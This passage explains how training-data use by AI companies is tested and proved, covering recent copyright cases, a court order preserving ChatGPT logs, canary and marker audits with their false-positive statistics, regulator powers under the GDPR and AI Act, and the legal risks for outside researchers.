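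*Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week, shows that an unsuccessful extraction test can be misleading. Meta's expert could not get its Llama models to produce more than 50 words from any of the authors' books, even with prompts designed to make them repeat training data. Yet Meta's records showed that it had downloaded books from pirate libraries for training. Meta still won, mainly because the authors had not presented good evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. So proof that a company used a work doesn't by itself decide whether the use was lawful.

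A company may also admit something that would be hard to prove with a test. GEMA sued the music generator Suno over six songs and won most of its case in July 2026. Suno denied copying the songs directly, but *KI-Urteil* reports that it admitted in court to using "Forever Young" during development. That ruling is not final either.

Records are stronger evidence than a model's behavior only if they are complete. In 2024, lawyers for The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, reported that OpenAI engineers had erased some results of the lawyers' search through the company's training data. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI disputed their account. Whoever inspects training data should keep separate, dated copies of the results.

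### The chats OpenAI had to keep

The same lawsuit led to an order that overrode users' choices about their own chats. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT had given people passages from their articles, and feared that OpenAI would delete the evidence. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. These included temporary chats and chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally removes within 30 days.

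The order covered free accounts and most paid ones, but not large business and education accounts or customers with zero data retention, whose prompts OpenAI was not storing. The duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, though OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved. A judge later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

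The publishers needed the sample because an outside test can show that ChatGPT is able to reproduce an article, but not how often it did so for ordinary users.

The order also complicates audits of deletion. Suppose a user had planted a marker in a chat that summer, deleted the chat and later found the marker in an export of OpenAI's logs. The marker would have proved that OpenAI kept the text, but not that it violated its policy, which allowed it to keep data when the law required. A customer who wants protection from such orders needs a provider that never stores the text.

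### Turning a result into evidence

Random markers with held-out controls give a judge a known false-positive rate. That rate no longer holds if the auditor runs many tests and reports only the successes.

Suppose a publisher tests 100 articles that a company never used, each with a false-positive rate of 1%. If the tests are independent,

chance of at least one false alarm = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The publisher is therefore more likely than not to find an article that appears to prove its case. If the publisher shows the court only that article, the stated 1% error rate is badly misleading.

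One correction is to divide the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm across 100 articles below 1%, the publisher would need a rate of 0.01% for each article, so a planted string would have to rank first among 10,000 strings. This works even if the tests are related, but it makes faint traces hard to detect. A publisher that only needs to show that the company used some of its articles can count the positives instead. If the tests are independent, 100 tests at the 1% level would produce five or more false alarms in only about one audit in 300.

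The auditor has to fix the number of tests, the cutoff and the marker list in advance. To reliably date the list without revealing the strings, the auditor can publish a hash of the file instead of depositing the list with a third party. If the auditor later changes even one character, the hash will no longer match. The auditor should also record where each planted string went and who could see the held-out ones, since a held-out string that leaks can no longer serve as a control.

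A second laboratory should repeat the test with different markers as well as the original ones. Repeating it with the original markers can catch a software error or a false report, but it can't correct a result that arose by luck, because a planted string that ranked first by luck will rank first again whenever anyone runs the same test on the same model. A better plan is to publish two independent sets of markers and reserve one for the second laboratory. If each test has a false-positive rate of 1%, the chance that both give a false alarm is 1 in 10,000.

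Even when a test is sound, the probability that a company used a text also depends on the other evidence. Suppose a test catches half of the companies that used a text and wrongly flags 1% of those that didn't. If the other evidence suggested to a judge a 10% chance that the company had used the text, a positive result should raise that to about 85%. If the judge started at 1%, it should rise only to about 34%. Civil courts in England and the US generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not, so the same result could be enough in the first case and not in the second. A negative result would only roughly halve the judge's starting estimate, because the test misses half of the companies that used the text.

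### What only an authority can require

Regulators and courts can often demand more access than a company sells to outside auditors. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, national privacy regulators can audit a company, order it to provide information, and get access to personal data and the equipment used to process it. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models in certain circumstances and request access to them, including their source code.

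Token probabilities are probably the easiest evidence to request from a company. They would let an auditor run a rank test on a model that otherwise returns only text, and the company wouldn't have to reveal its training data. An auditor can learn more from training records, but they expose more of the company's secrets. Server logs are the best way to check whether the company stored a prompt.

Canaries can make such a search much easier. Suppose a regulator puts random strings in chats from 1,000 ordinary-looking accounts with training turned off. A year later, it orders the company to search its training files for the strings. The search would find a string that the model had trained on but not memorized, which an outside test would miss. The regulator would still have to check that the company searched all of its files and trained on the ones with matches.

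A regulator could also supervise a test of memorization. It would generate 2,000 strings, toss a coin to decide whether each should go into the training data, and check that the company trained on those selected. After training, the company would deposit a hash of the model's parameters so that it couldn't swap in a different model. The regulator's staff would then score all 2,000 strings on the company's machines. The test would measure what the model memorizes, but it wouldn't show whether the company obeyed an opt-out, because the company would have agreed to train on the strings.

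### For and against mandatory audits

Companies that test voluntarily are a poor sample of the industry. Those that tried the French library were willing to look for leaks, and those with the worst practices are probably the least willing. A legal requirement to test for leaks would reach them too, and a developer can plant a few thousand canaries in a large dataset at little cost. It would also help people who can't run their own tests, such as hospital patients, who can't plant markers in their own records.

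A weak audit could do harm by officially clearing a careless company. If the law required only membership inference tests, most large models would probably pass whether or not they had memorized personal data. Companies could also make canary tests easier to pass by choosing canaries that are easy to forget or by training on them early. Stronger audits are expensive, since some need dozens of reference models, and small companies would find them harder to afford than large ones. Auditors with access to private chats and unreleased models would also be attractive targets for thieves.

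The case for requiring canary tests is strongest for companies that train on private chats or medical records. A rule could require each of these companies to report how many canaries it planted, what kind, how often and when, and every result, rather than reach a pass mark. Researchers could then identify weak test designs, and regulators could decide which companies to inspect.

### Legal risks for outside researchers

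Until such rules exist, much of the evidence will come from people who test services without permission. Companies' terms often ban trying to extract training data or sending many automated requests, and a company can close a researcher's account mid-study. It may also challenge the evidence in court. In 2024, OpenAI accused The New York Times of paying someone to "hack" its products, using what OpenAI called deceptive prompts to make ChatGPT reproduce articles.

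In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids unauthorized access to computers. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, and the Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't prevent a company from suing, and testing whether a chatbot was trained on novels may not count as security research. Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter in 2024 asking AI companies to promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith.

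European researchers also have to consider privacy law. The CNIL warned its volunteers that an extraction test can count as processing personal data, because it may bring out details about real people. It presumed that their tests were compatible with the purpose the data was collected for, but they still had to secure the results, restrict access to them and make no decisions about individuals. A researcher working alone can't assume the same treatment. Testing with invented secrets reduces the risk of exposing personal data, although a model may still produce somebody's real phone number when asked for a fake one.

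A company wrongly accused of training on private chats could sue the researcher who published the accusation for defamation. Keeping the full list of tests, including the negative ones, would help researchers defend their claims.

Honeytokens are usually safer when researchers plant them in their own accounts and watch their own servers. Reddit's marked post and the Dragos study both followed this pattern. Recording a stranger's attempt to use a fake password is very different from then accessing the stranger's computer, which could be a crime even if the stranger is a thief.
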